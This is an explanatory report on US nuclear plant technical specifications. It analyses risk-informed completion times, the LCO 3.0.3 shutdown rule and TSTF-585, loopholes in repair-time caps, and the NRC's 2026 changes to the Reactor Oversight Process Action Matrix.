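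The NRC and the industry disagreed in 2017 over when owners should have to allow for a common cause. The NRC wanted them to do so unless they could establish with "a high degree of confidence" that the working equipment was free of the fault. In *Description of Common Cause Failure Treatment* (2017), the industry objected that inspectors might disagree about what counts as high confidence. It proposed that owners should have to allow for a common cause only if, by the end of the fixed completion time, they had not finished investigating how far the fault extended.

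The final rule uses the industry's test. An owner who has not finished the investigation can include the higher chance of a second failure in the calculation or take precautions that protect the remaining equipment. The NRC added a requirement that these precautions not already be included in the calculation.

Letting owners choose between these options is a weakness. An owner of the invented plant who took the second option could keep the 19-day limit, even though the calculated limit was less than six days until the investigation was complete. The precautions might well reduce the risk enough to justify the longer limit, but nobody has to show that they do. The industry's test also depends on the quality of the investigation, since a finished investigation can still miss the cause.

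Common-cause failure is difficult to include in the calculation because duplicate equipment rarely fails together, so there are few data. In September 2017, the NRC and the industry argued about how to handle this in the models the NRC uses to judge the seriousness of past events and inspection findings. Schwab (2017), in *Summary of the September 19, 2017, Public Meeting*, reported the industry's view that the NRC's approach was sometimes too pessimistic and that nobody had questioned the data enough. The NRC replied that the data set was already small and that using less of it would increase the uncertainty. The industry suggested repeating the calculations with higher and lower estimates of common-cause failure, which would at least show when the results depended on those estimates.

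### What the risk model can miss

The accuracy of a calculated time depends on the risk model. The NRC expects models to cover fires, floods, earthquakes, high winds and transport accidents as well as breakdowns inside the plant, unless the owner can show that a hazard would not affect the decision. An owner without a detailed model of a hazard can use a deliberately pessimistic estimate. For earthquakes, this can be a fixed penalty added to the increase in risk. A penalty of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year would shorten the invented plant's limit from 19 days to about 17.

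The NRC argues that most uncertainties in the model have little effect on completion times, because an error tends to affect the baseline and the degraded state in similar ways. This is true of some errors, such as leaving out an accident that is equally likely with or without the generator. That omission lowers both frequencies by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

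It does not hold for errors that multiply the risk. If the grid fails twice as often as the model assumes, the accidents that a generator would prevent become twice as frequent, and the difference in risk between the two states doubles. The invented plant would then use up its budget in under ten days instead of 19. Analysts have the same problem if they omit a hazard that makes the broken equipment more important, such as a storm that cuts off the grid.

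Assumptions about people can also lengthen the permitted time. Owners may include a precaution in the model if they have written it into procedures and allowed for human error. In its guidance on permanent changes, the NRC warns against relying too heavily on such precautions, particularly when the owner is optimistic about their reliability.

No model includes failures that nobody has thought of, as the NRC acknowledges in the same guidance. The NRC addresses this with *defence in depth*, several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends entirely on one. This is a good reason to keep limits that do not depend on the calculation, such as the 30-day maximum and the ban on using calculated times after the loss of a safety function. The formula also leaves out the risk of shutting down, so it can make a longer repair time look worse than it is.

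### Adopting the programme

A plant owner needs a licence amendment to use calculated times. For example, the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania applied for one in April 2021, and the NRC planned an audit to support its review, according to the agency's *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2*.

The NRC requires the plant's risk model to match the plant as built and operated, and to reflect its operating experience. Independent experts must have reviewed the model against an industry standard. The owner must address their findings, train the staff who will use the programme, and show that the model includes each system whose completion time might change. The programme normally applies only in modes 1 and 2, though an owner can extend it to some shutdown modes if the model supports this.

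In May 2017 the NRC proposed requiring that a plant's approach, methods and data all be acceptable to the agency, according to *Risk Evaluation Approaches* (2017). The 2018 template requires this only of the approaches and methods. The NRC still reviews the plant's model when it considers an application, but the shortage of data on common-cause failures would have been a good reason to keep the requirement for data.

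The agency approved a further change, TSTF-591, in 2023. Richards, Lashley and colleagues (2024) reissued it for the TSTF in *Correction of TSTF-591, Revision 0* after finding an error in the text for Westinghouse plants. Under TSTF-591, the technical specifications must list the hazards that each calculation covers and the model or estimate used for each hazard. The owner needs NRC approval to change how it assesses these hazards. The limits on risk and the 30-day maximum stay the same.

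TSTF-591 also changes how owners can adopt new calculation methods. The 2018 template required owners to get the NRC's approval before using any method the NRC had not already accepted. An owner that adopts TSTF-591 can use a newly developed method once the method has passed a type of expert review endorsed by the NRC and the owner has sent the NRC a report. The NRC's *Draft Model Safety Evaluation* explains that NRC staff do not need to act before the owner uses such a method. If the reviewers' objections to the method itself are unresolved, the owner must get the NRC's approval first. The quality of these expert reviews therefore matters more than it did under the 2018 template.

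### Whether plants use all the time they have

The formula for permanent changes assumes that an outage lasts the full completion time. If crews usually finish early, such as completing a repair in two of the ten permitted days, the formula overstates the risk added by a longer limit.

But a longer limit can also change how often equipment is out of service. The NRC recognises that some owners want more time so they can do planned maintenance while the reactor is running instead of during shutdowns. The plant might then spend more of the year without a backup, even if each outage stayed well within its limit. In these cases, the NRC wants owners to consider the effect on shutdown risk too, since doing the work earlier may leave more equipment available when the reactor is off.

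The limit on the programme's long-run effect partly deals with this. If the invented plant had no second failure and used its full 19 days, the 16 days beyond the fixed time would add about 8.4 × 10⁻⁶. The long-run limit is 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so a second outage of that length in the same year would take the plant well over it if the owner assessed that year alone. However, owners assess the effect periodically, and a longer period could average out a bad year.

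The generator repair at Palo Verde took 57 of its permitted 62 days, which is longer than a calculated time could have allowed. An owner facing a repair that long today would still have to ask the NRC for a one-off extension or shut the reactor down.

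## When shutting down carries its own risk

The formula for added core damage probability compares a plant with broken equipment to the same plant with everything working. But a crew whose generator has just failed can only choose between keeping the reactor running during the repair and shutting it down, and a shutdown can itself go wrong.

*Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), a proposal sent to the NRC, gives the reasons that the TSTF, the reactor owners' joint body, wants to avoid hurried shutdowns. Most of the equipment in the technical specifications is on standby, so a reactor at steady power runs just as well without it. Going from full power to cold shutdown uses many systems and procedures that are otherwise unused, and any of them may fail. Many plants also run from one refuelling to the next without stopping, so operators practise rapid shutdowns mainly in simulators.

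Under the default shutdown rule, LCO 3.0.3, operators have one hour to begin shutting down the plant. The industry's complaint is mostly about this first hour, when operators must stop maintenance and tests, restore systems that are out of service or plan to do without them, and tell grid controllers to find replacement power. This may happen at night or on a holiday, when few staff are on site. Mann argued that people make more mistakes under this kind of time pressure. The NRC's standard deadlines for reaching each mode allow for the strain on equipment, and the NRC considers them long enough for an orderly shutdown from full power.

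Some faults make the shutdown itself more dangerous. The low-pressure part of the emergency cooling system may also remove decay heat once the reactor has cooled. If that part is broken, shutting down moves the plant towards a state in which it needs the broken equipment. Similarly, a plant that has lost both diesel generators and one of its grid circuits can still get power from its main generator, but loses that source when the reactor shuts down.

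The main argument for stopping early is that decay heat falls quickly. It is about 6% of full power just after the chain reaction stops and less than 1% a day later. If the grid fails on Tuesday, a crew that shut down on Monday has much less heat to remove and more time to restore power.

### Comparing the two risks

The decision depends on which of these is smaller:

risk of continuing = core damage frequency with the fault × repair time

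risk of stopping = chance of core damage during shutdown and restart + (core damage frequency while shut down × repair time)

The invented plant from the previous section has a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year with one generator out. Suppose shutting down and restarting together carry a 2 × 10⁻⁶ chance of core damage, and the frequency while the plant is shut down with the generator still broken is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

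| Repair time | Risk of continuing | Risk of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 days | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 days | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

With these figures, continuing is safer for any repair shorter than about five days.

In practice the crew does not know how long the repair will take. If they wait a day and then have to shut down anyway, they run both risks. Suppose they have an even chance of finishing within a day. Waiting adds a risk of about 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ and has an even chance of avoiding one of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so it is worthwhile. If the fault had raised the core damage frequency to 2 × 10⁻³ per year, a day's wait would add about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than the whole risk of shutting down. However, a fault that serious might also make the shutdown more dangerous, and the better choice would then depend on which risk had grown more.

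LCO 3.0.3 involves no such comparison. It requires the same shutdown whether a plant has lost its emergency cooling or its control room air conditioning.

### Earlier changes to the rule

The NRC has relaxed the default rule before. The rule originally required pressurised water reactors to reach hot standby within one hour. Generic Letter 80-30 gave them an hour to prepare and six more to get there. *Final Safety Evaluation of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler TSTF-597, Revision 0* (Mehta, 2024) approved dropping the rule's requirement that boiling water reactors pass through mode 2.

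Another template, TSTF-426, exempted particular systems from the rule at plants built by Combustion Engineering when both trains of a system had failed. Instead of starting to shut down, most of these plants would have 24 hours to restore one train. For relief valves that reduce pressure in the cooling system, the limit would rise from one hour to eight. The extra time applied only when the crew discovered a second failure, so an owner could not use it to switch off the second train deliberately. For several systems, operators also had to verify that a named backup was working.

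The NRC's *Model Safety Evaluation for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications Task Force Traveler* describes the analysis behind TSTF-426, which examined the systems one at a time. One was the boration system, which adds boron to the coolant and can stop the chain reaction if the control rods fail to drop. The analysts assumed that a plant would lose the whole system once every three years, use all 24 hours each time, and suffer core damage in every accident in which the rods failed to drop. Even so, the added core damage frequency was 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per year, far below the NRC's guideline of 1 × 10⁻⁶.

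The NRC also reasoned that the extra time would not make an accident's consequences worse, because an accident during the existing six-hour shutdown with both trains out could already cause radiation doses outside the plant above the legal limits. This is correct about the size of the doses, but an accident has four times as long to happen in 24 hours as in six, so the case for the change depended on such accidents being rare.

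### The proposal to relax LCO 3.0.3

TSTF-585 went much further because it changed the default rule itself. Murry presented the idea for the TSTF in March 2020 (*Proposal to Revise LCO 3.0.3*). The TSTF discussed it with the NRC at a workshop that October and sent the agency a draft in April 2021.

Under the draft, operators would still have an hour before starting to shut down, but could take 24 hours if the failure was unplanned and they had assessed and managed the risk. They could use the time to repair the fault, prepare for the shutdown or ask the NRC for more time. To prepare, they might bring in a second crew and rehearse the shutdown in a simulator with the same equipment out of service.

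As safeguards, the draft required the risk assessment to include all inoperable equipment in the technical specifications and the crew to know the likely cause of the failure. If the crew did not know how far the fault extended, they had to allow for a common cause. If they discovered after ten hours that the risk was unacceptable, they would have to start shutting down immediately and reach mode 3 within six hours.

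The draft also excluded failures in the distribution system, which carries power to the plant's equipment. Mann identified this as the only system on the rule's list whose loss affects normal operation, and the draft always required a shutdown if its failure meant losing a safety function. The shorter limits in other specifications would also remain. A plant that has lost three of its four power sources has lost either both generators, which has a two-hour limit, or one generator and both grid circuits. Losing one generator and one circuit already has a 12-hour limit, so the full 24 hours would rarely be available for lost power sources.

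### The industry's evidence

Mann reviewed owners' event reports from 2010 to 2020 and found 52 immediate shutdowns that the specifications required in about 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 19 reactor-years. A comparison with the emergency notifications that plants send to the NRC showed that operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3. Mann concluded that more time would often avoid a shutdown.

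This is the applicant's own analysis, and the NRC later asked the TSTF for the data behind it. If the figures are right, crews can often repair these faults within hours, which supports waiting. But the figures do not show that shutting down is more dangerous than waiting, because that depends on how likely a rapid shutdown is to cause an accident. The draft argued that shutdowns carry risk but did not estimate that risk.

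The rarity of these shutdowns also limits how much the change could improve safety. At the invented figure of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per shutdown and restart, all 52 would have added about 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected core damage accidents. A thousand years of normal operation at the invented plant's baseline would add 1 × 10⁻², so avoiding all the shutdowns would have reduced the total by about 1%. Owners would probably notice the reduction in lost electricity more than the gain in safety.

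### What the NRC asked in 2024

By November 2024 the TSTF had expanded its request to give operators six hours, instead of one, before they had to begin any shutdown under LCO 3.0.3. It also planned to raise the limit on added core damage probability for the 24-hour option from 1 × 10⁻⁶ in earlier versions to 1 × 10⁻⁵, if the crew took precautions and considered risks that they could not calculate.

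Honcharik (2024), in *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF*, recorded the NRC's requests. The agency wanted:

- a fuller explanation of why moving from one hour to six was safe
- a clearer account of how owners would measure the risk, including risk that accumulated before the decision
- the TSTF to consider a limit on "instantaneous risk", so that very dangerous failures would still lead to a shutdown
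- a basis for shutting down in less than six hours where appropriate
- written records showing why a crew had judged it acceptable to continue

The participants also discussed conditions that are clearly low-risk but missing from the risk model, such as the loss of all leak monitors. A strict numerical test would deny plants in these conditions the extra time. The TSTF agreed to look for separate criteria. The NRC made no decisions at the meeting.

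The request about instantaneous risk addresses a gap in the limits. A limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ over 24 hours allows an average increase in core damage frequency of 3.65 × 10⁻³ per year, yet owners who use calculated completion times may not voluntarily enter a state with a frequency above 1 × 10⁻³ per year, even briefly. The 24-hour option applies only to unplanned failures, but a crew that keeps the reactor at power for another day after such a failure is choosing to stay in that state.

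The limit also is not directly tied to the risk of shutting down. If a rapid shutdown carries a 2 × 10⁻⁶ chance of core damage, as at the invented plant, waiting at a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁶ meets the limit but is more dangerous. A rule based on comparing the two risks would allow a delay only when the delay was likely to be safer. That rule would be hard to apply because it would require, within a few hours of the failure, a reliable estimate of the risk of shutting down with that particular set of equipment broken.

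### The version listed as approved

The NRC approved Revision 5 of TSTF-585 on 13 January 2026, according to the PWR Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025), which the group must have updated after the November 2025 date on its cover. The group represents owners of pressurised water reactors, and its summary gives these terms:

| Situation | Standard rule | 2021 draft | Revision 5 |
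|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned failure, risk acceptable and managed | 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risk unacceptable or not assessed | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Planned entry into the rule | 1 hour | 1 hour | 6 hours |

The times are the longest operators can wait before starting to shut down. A search did not find the NRC's final safety evaluation, and the catalogue gives no numerical risk limit, so it is unclear whether the approved text includes the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ or any limit on instantaneous risk.

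If the summary is accurate, the six-hour minimum is the more surprising change, because it applies even when the crew has found the risk unacceptable. If core damage frequency rose by 1 × 10⁻² per year, the five additional hours would add about 6 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. Operators could still shut down sooner, but would no longer be required to.

Each plant needs a licence amendment to adopt the new rule. The NRC lets owners apply after it has approved a template, so the April 2026 application from the Callaway plant in Missouri supports the catalogue's account. Sierra (2026), in *Callaway Plant, Unit 1*, estimated that the NRC's review would take 40 hours of staff time and finish by 25 September. The review can be this short because the NRC examines the general argument when it approves the template. A weakness in the template could therefore affect every plant that adopts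 it.

### Permission to depart from the rules

An owner who expects a shutdown to do more harm than good can ask the NRC for a *notice of enforcement discretion*, in which the agency agrees not to enforce a particular limit for a set period. The plant is still in violation while the notice lasts, because the limit does not change. An emergency licence amendment avoids the violation by changing the limit.

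In its guidance on these notices, which Mann quoted, the NRC describes full-power operation and cold shutdown as the two safest modes and says that moving between them can increase risk. It still expects owners to comply with their licences, except when compliance would put the plant through an unnecessary transient with no corresponding benefit to health and safety.

Owners can rarely obtain a notice of enforcement discretion within the one hour that LCO 3.0.3 allows. The TSTF presented the 24-hour option partly as time to apply for one. This would help an owner whose repair needed 30 hours instead of 24. It could also make extensions easier to accumulate, since an owner could delay for a day under the rule, then receive a period of enforcement discretion, and then an amended limit. Each step might be reasonable, but someone would need to assess the risk of the whole period.

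In an emergency, operators may have no time to ask. Another NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets them take reasonable action that departs from the licence or technical specifications if public health and safety immediately require it and no action within the rules would obviously give adequate protection. At least one licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Suppose a procedure required the crew to switch off a pump with a failed instrument, but the pump was the only one still cooling the core. With that approval, the crew could leave it running without committing a violation.

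The emergency rule would not help an owner who needed another day to finish a repair, because that owner has time to contact the NRC and can comply by shutting down.

### How far to shut down

The traditional specifications usually required Westinghouse plants to go to mode 5 (cold shutdown), but the industry argued that mode 4 (hot shutdown) was often safer. In 2005 the Nuclear Energy Institute submitted a risk study of the alternatives, and the NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* evaluates that study.

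Whether a plant is safer in mode 4 (hot shutdown) or mode 5 (cold shutdown) depends on what has failed. In mode 4, the plant can still remove heat through its steam generators, and steam can drive one of the pumps that supply them with water. In mode 5, the plant depends mainly on electric pumps, so mode 4 has an advantage when the fault is in the power supply. Stopping in mode 4 also spares the crew the rest of the cooldown. In mode 5, however, the coolant is below its normal boiling point, so a leak would release much less energy.

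Changing the end state created an unexpected loophole. A plant may generally enter any mode where the required actions allow it to stay indefinitely, so the owner of a plant in mode 5 could argue that it was now free to start up as far as mode 4 without making the repair. In July 2009 the NRC asked the TSTF to close this loophole in TSTF-422, the TSTF's template for Combustion Engineering plants, and the TSTF added a note to every action that used the new end state. The NRC's own standard text for Westinghouse plants requires a risk assessment before such a plant can move up to mode 4, but does not restrict one that is shutting down.

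### Restarting the reactor

After an ordinary shutdown, operators normally have to repair the equipment before returning to a mode that requires it. The rules on indefinite operation and risk assessments allow some exceptions, and an individual specification can add its own.

A plant's recent history can affect how quickly a safety structure must be restored. Some plants have a shield building, a concrete structure around the containment that limits the escape of radioactivity after an accident. Workers remove sections of it during refuelling. The PWR Owners Group lists an approved change, TSTF-601, that gives these plants 72 hours instead of 24 to restore the building in modes 3 and 4, but only after refuelling and before the chain reaction restarts. The longer time is acceptable because the fuel gives off less heat and contains less radioactive material at that point than just after running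 at power.

The NRC has to authorise a restart after a plant breaches a safety limit. It has a separate process, in Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, for plants shut down because of serious performance or operational problems. A panel of NRC staff lists the issues that the owner must resolve before restart. Repairing the failed equipment may not be enough, because the owner also has to deal with the causes, which can include poor maintenance or management. The panel can keep the plant under closer inspection after it restarts.

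A plant that closed permanently needs a wider check. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, and its owner later decided to restart it. Resident inspectors and additional staff oversaw the restoration work every day, according to the NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant Restart Inspection Report 05000255/2025003* (2025). When forecasters expected heavy rain in June 2025, the inspectors assessed the plant's protection against flooding. In a later inspection that ended in March 2026, they found two violations of very low safety significance. The NRC recorded them without issuing a formal citation, according to its *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026).

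## How repeated deviations are added up

Completion times limit how long each breakdown can last, but not how many a plant can have. The NRC used to limit the total time as well, but only for a few groups of systems. Since 2000 it has also counted faults across each plant, and it uses the results to decide how closely to inspect the plant and whether to let it keep running.

### The loophole of 1991

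Suppose a specification requires two systems, A and B. Operators have seven days to repair A and three days to repair B. If both are out of service, operators have three days to restore one of them. In theory, a crew could obey these limits forever without ever having both systems working. The NRC and the plants helping to develop the new standard text discussed this flaw in such limits in 1991, according to the Technical Specifications Task Force's *Eliminate Second Completion Times Limiting Time From Discovery of Failure To Meet* (2005).

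| Day | Event | Deadline for A | Deadline for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A fails | Day 7 | None |
| 6 | B fails | Day 7 | Day 9 |
| 6.5 | The crew repairs A | None | Day 9 |
| 8 | A fails again | Day 15 | Day 9 |
| 8.5 | The crew repairs B | Day 15 | None |
| 14 | B fails again | Day 15 | Day 17 |
| 14.5 | The crew repairs A | None | Day 17 |

Every repair in the table is on time, because a system's allowed repair time starts over each time it fails. But the plant has been in deviation since day 0, and the pattern could continue indefinitely.

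The NRC closed the loophole by adding a deadline that ran from the discovery that the plant did not meet the limiting condition. For A and B, that deadline would be ten days. The crew would have to start shutting down on day 10 in the table, even though A, which is out of service, has five days left on its own deadline.

The ten-day cap was the sum of the two repair times, so it allowed for one full-length breakdown of each system. If A failed on day 0 and B failed just before day 7, a crew that repaired A on time would have until almost day 10 to repair B. A third breakdown gave the crew no extra time.

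A memo of August 1991 gave this method, and recommended adding the longest and shortest times if a specification had more than two. (The TSTF describes the memo as the NRC's, but its author gave a Pittsburgh telephone number, so he may have worked for Westinghouse, which was based there.) The standard texts included these caps:

| Equipment | Individual repair times | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Grid circuits and diesel generators | 72 hours each | 6 days |
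| Auxiliary feedwater pumps | 7 days or 72 hours | 10 days |
| Containment sprays and coolers, if the sprays also remove iodine | 72 hours and 7 days | 10 days |
| Containment sprays and coolers, if they do not | 7 days each | 14 days |
| Power distribution | 8 hours, 2 hours and 2 hours | 16 hours |

The cap for power distribution does not follow the memo's method, which would give ten hours.

The industry argued that such a sequence of breakdowns would never happen. The NRC wanted the cap anyway, because in 1991 it had no other process for preventing or responding to one.

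The cap closed the loophole in the table but did little to limit frequent breakdowns in general, because it covered only a single unbroken period of deviation. If both systems worked at the same time, even for an instant, the period ended and the next breakdown started a new one. A plant that had A and B working together for one hour every nine days would be in deviation more than 99% of the time without ever reaching the ten-day cap.

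### Replacing the cap with a programme

The caps had almost no effect on operations until owners began asking for longer repair times on the basis of risk. Each cap was a sum of repair times, so lengthening one repair time also lengthened the cap. In 2001 and 2002 the NRC objected to two such requests because they added a time based on risk to a time based on engineering judgement. It later approved both, but by then the industry had proposed removing the caps. The proposal, TSTF-439, came from the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in February 2002.

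The TSTF argued that newer regulation had made the caps unnecessary. It relied mainly on the *Maintenance Rule*, 10 CFR 50.65, which requires owners to set performance goals for important equipment, monitor the equipment against them and take corrective action when it falls short. Before maintenance, owners must also assess and manage the risk from all risk-significant equipment that is out of service.

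In March 2003 the NRC replied that its guidance on these risk assessments was not specific enough for the agency to be sure that every owner's programme would control the cumulative risk that the caps had limited. It asked the TSTF to explain how the programmes would produce equivalent limits and what calculations would support them.

That September, the two sides agreed to a compromise that removed the caps but added a statement to the standard text that alternating between conditions indefinitely was inconsistent with the basis of the completion times. Owners would also need administrative controls to limit the total time in any unbroken period of deviation. The NRC approved the change on 1 December 2005, and its *Revision of AP1000 GTS Section 1.3, Completion Times* (2014) applied it to the specifications for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design.

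The compromise did not fully answer the NRC's question. The 2005 proposal describes the monitoring programmes in general terms but includes no calculation of cumulative risk.

In some ways the Maintenance Rule is stronger than the caps. If a generator broke down six times in a year and worked normally in between, the cap would never apply, but the breakdowns should show up when the owner compares the generator's performance with its goal. The rule also covers combinations of equipment from different specifications. The caps could also be too strict. Many plants have four containment spray and cooling trains and need only two, so a plant with one train out of service still has a spare.

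The disadvantage is that the limit is now less definite. An inspector could check a ten-day cap with a calendar. Under the new wording, the owner's controls must ensure that completion times are not "inappropriately extended", and two owners could reasonably disagree about what that means. The Maintenance Rule is also slow, since owners may evaluate their monitoring as rarely as once every 24 months. Those evaluations might eventually show that the plant in the table is badly maintained, but the cap would have required a shutdown on day 10.

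The loss of safety is probably small, because the loophole arises only if several breakdowns occur in an unlikely order. It hardly exists for some equipment. For example, a plant that loses two auxiliary feedwater trains must begin shutting down, so its crew could alternate between them only by repairing one during the hours allowed for the shutdown. Still, the caps could have been kept alongside the Maintenance Rule, and the main argument for removing them was that they complicated the specifications.

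### Colours and indicators

The TSTF also argued that frequent breakdowns would harm a plant's rating under the *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC's system for inspecting and assessing operating reactors. It covers seven areas, called *cornerstones*, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Three concern reactor accidents: the events that can start one, the equipment that limits its effects, and the barriers that contain radioactivity. The other four are emergency planning, protecting the public from radiation, protecting workers from it, and security.

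The NRC gets its information from inspections and from figures that owners report every quarter. When inspectors find a problem that the owner should have prevented, the agency assesses its significance and gives it a colour. For problems that a risk model can measure, the boundaries have traditionally been these increases in core damage frequency:

| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency |
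|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Below 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year |
| White | Low | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Red | High | Above 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year |

These figures are averages over a year. At the invented plant from earlier sections, a week without one generator adds about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage. If poor maintenance caused the breakdown, the finding would be White. After about 19 days, the finding would be Yellow and the plant would have used up its budget for a calculated completion time. An owner can therefore finish a repair within the permitted time and still receive a serious finding for the poor maintenance that caused the breakdown.

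The quarterly figures, called *performance indicators*, have colours too. One is the number of unplanned reactor trips (sudden shutdowns, automatic or manual) per 7,000 *critical hours*, the hours in which the chain reaction is sustaining itself:

trip rate = trips in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the same period

A reactor that ran all year would have 8,760 critical hours, so 7,000 is about 80% of a year. When the process began, a rate above 3 was White, above 6 Yellow and above 25 Red. A plant with three trips in 8,500 critical hours would have a rate of about 2.5, which is Green, but three trips in 6,000 hours would give a rate of 3.5, which is White.

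Adjusting for operating time makes plants easier to compare, but counting manual trips might make operators hesitate to stop the reactor by hand when they know that another trip will turn the indicator White.

### From routine inspection to a shutdown order

The NRC uses the colours to place each plant in a column of its *Action Matrix*, a table that sets out how the agency should respond. It changed the criteria on 14 May 2026 (NRC, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, 2026). The table below compares the new criteria with those in the 2024 version of the NRC manual.

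| Column | Criteria in 2024 | Criteria since May 2026 | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything Green | Everything Green, apart from White findings that the owner identified | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two White results in a group of related cornerstones | Any number of other White results | Inspectors review the owner's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One Yellow, or three White at once in a cornerstone or group of related cornerstones | One Yellow | Inspectors also check independently how far the problem extends |
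| 4 | One Red, several Yellow, or several or repeated degraded cornerstones | One Red or several Yellow | Broad inspection, including safety culture; possible shutdown order |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Unacceptable performance | Shutdown order |

Under the 2024 rules, a *degraded cornerstone* was one with a Yellow result or three White results at the same time. Now it must have a Yellow result, so White results no longer add up to a more serious category. Owners with several White results in the same cornerstone must still analyse them together, but a plant with six White results would stay in column 2.

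The total risk from three White findings can vary widely. Three at 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year each would add 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times the minimum for a Yellow finding. Three at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ would add 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, less than half that minimum. The old rule treated both groups as equivalent to a Yellow. Adding the estimated risks would be more accurate than either version of the matrix, at least for equipment faults. It would not work for findings about emergency planning or security, which may have no meaningful core damage frequency.

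Until December 2015, the NRC classed a cornerstone as degraded once it had two White results. The agency then raised the number to three, and in 2026 it stopped counting White results towards column 3. Both changes may be reasonable if plants have become safer, but each makes it easier for minor problems to accumulate without a stronger response.

The 2026 manual is also inconsistent about how long a plant can stay in column 3. Under its instructions for quarterly reviews, staff must still apply column 4 when a degraded cornerstone lasts more than five consecutive quarters, but the criteria for column 4 no longer include this. The owner of a plant in its sixth quarter in column 3 with a single Yellow finding could reasonably ask which part applies.

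No number of findings automatically halts a reactor. When a plant is in column 4, the NRC must at least issue a letter recording what the owner has agreed to do, and it may also order a shutdown. It must order one only if it decides that performance is unacceptable, meaning that it no longer has reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public. The NRC's examples of unacceptable performance include several serious violations, loss of confidence that the plant is operating within its design, and repeated failure by managers to correct major problems. The NRC generally expects a plant to reach column 4 before its performance is judged unacceptable, but does not require it.

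Until the final decision, then, the NRC uses the matrix to decide how closely to inspect the plant. This seems sensible, because a count of past findings is weak evidence about whether the reactor is safe to run today. Two Yellow findings could both concern faults that the owner repaired months ago. Stopping the plant might then be a false halt, but the findings would still be a good reason to look for other problems.

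In rare cases, the NRC can choose a stronger or weaker response than the matrix prescribes, but the plant stays in the same column. The agency's most senior staff official must approve the decision, and the agency must publish it.

### Counting the same problem twice

A single failure can affect both an inspection finding and a performance indicator. The NRC tells staff not to count it twice. Staff remove the failure from the indicator's calculation and check whether the indicator would still be above its threshold.

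Suppose a plant has five trips in 7,000 critical hours, and one of them leads to a White finding. Without that trip the rate is 4, which is still above the original White threshold of 3, so the finding and the indicator both count. If the plant had only four trips, the rate without it would be 3, and only one of the two would count.

The rule now matters less for White results, because two have the same effect as one. It matters more for Yellow results, because a single one puts a plant in column 3 and two put it in column 4.

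### Problems that owners find themselves

Before May 2026, one White finding could put a plant in column 2 even if the owner had identified it. Now such a plant stays in column 1, and inspectors review the owner's analysis as part of their routine work.

The NRC already had an exception for old design faults, and it also covers more serious findings. It applies only if the owner found the fault through a voluntary review, corrects it within a reasonable time, and was unlikely to have found it earlier through normal tests. The fault must also not reflect a current weakness in how the owner runs the plant. Inspectors still follow up such a finding, but the NRC does not combine it with others in the matrix. The NRC says it wants to encourage owners to look for subtle problems before anyone needs the equipment. ONR did not make this argument, that leniency encourages honest reporting, in its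 guidance on operating rules.

The exception for old design faults is easier to defend than the one for White findings. A miscalculation from the 1970s is weak evidence about the present management. But an owner could cause several White problems through poor maintenance this year, report them all and remain in the top category, even though the reports, while welcome, would not improve the maintenance.

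### Recurring causes in minor findings

Green findings do not affect a plant's column, however many there are. The NRC looks for patterns in them by recording whether each finding involved one of three *cross-cutting areas*, which can affect any part of a plant. Since May 2026, the thresholds have been:

| Cross-cutting area | What counts as a theme | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | 20 findings | 12 months |
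| Finding and resolving problems | 12 findings | 12 months |
| Willingness of staff to raise safety concerns | One finding affecting more than one person, or certain NRC letters or enforcement actions | 18 months |

The low threshold for the last area makes sense. If staff are afraid to report problems, the other two counts become unreliable.

The NRC checks for themes twice a year, using overlapping periods. If the same theme appears in three consecutive checks, the agency opens a *cross-cutting issue*. For staff concerns, it normally waits for a fourth check, because problems with trust take longer to correct.

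The first and third checks cover separate years, so a site needs at least 40 findings on human performance, or 24 on identifying and resolving problems, over two years before the NRC opens an issue. The agency counts findings by site, not by reactor, so a site with three reactors has the same threshold as a site with one and will probably reach it sooner.

The consequences are mild. The NRC follows up with inspections. If the issue persists, the NRC can ask for a written response, a meeting or an assessment of the site's safety culture. Eventually, its officials may meet the owner's board of directors. The issue does not move the plant to another column. The NRC can close the issue while the site is still above the threshold if staff have gained confidence in what the owner is doing.

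Inspectors used to record a more specific cause within each area as well. The agency stopped this in May 2026, according to NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026). Broad categories are quicker to use, but they can hide a useful pattern. Ten findings that all involved badly written procedures would suggest an obvious remedy, and ten unrelated mistakes would not. Under the new system, both sites have ten findings in human performance, which is half the number needed for a theme. (Staff do separately look through two years of findings for trends, such as an unusual number involving procedures.)

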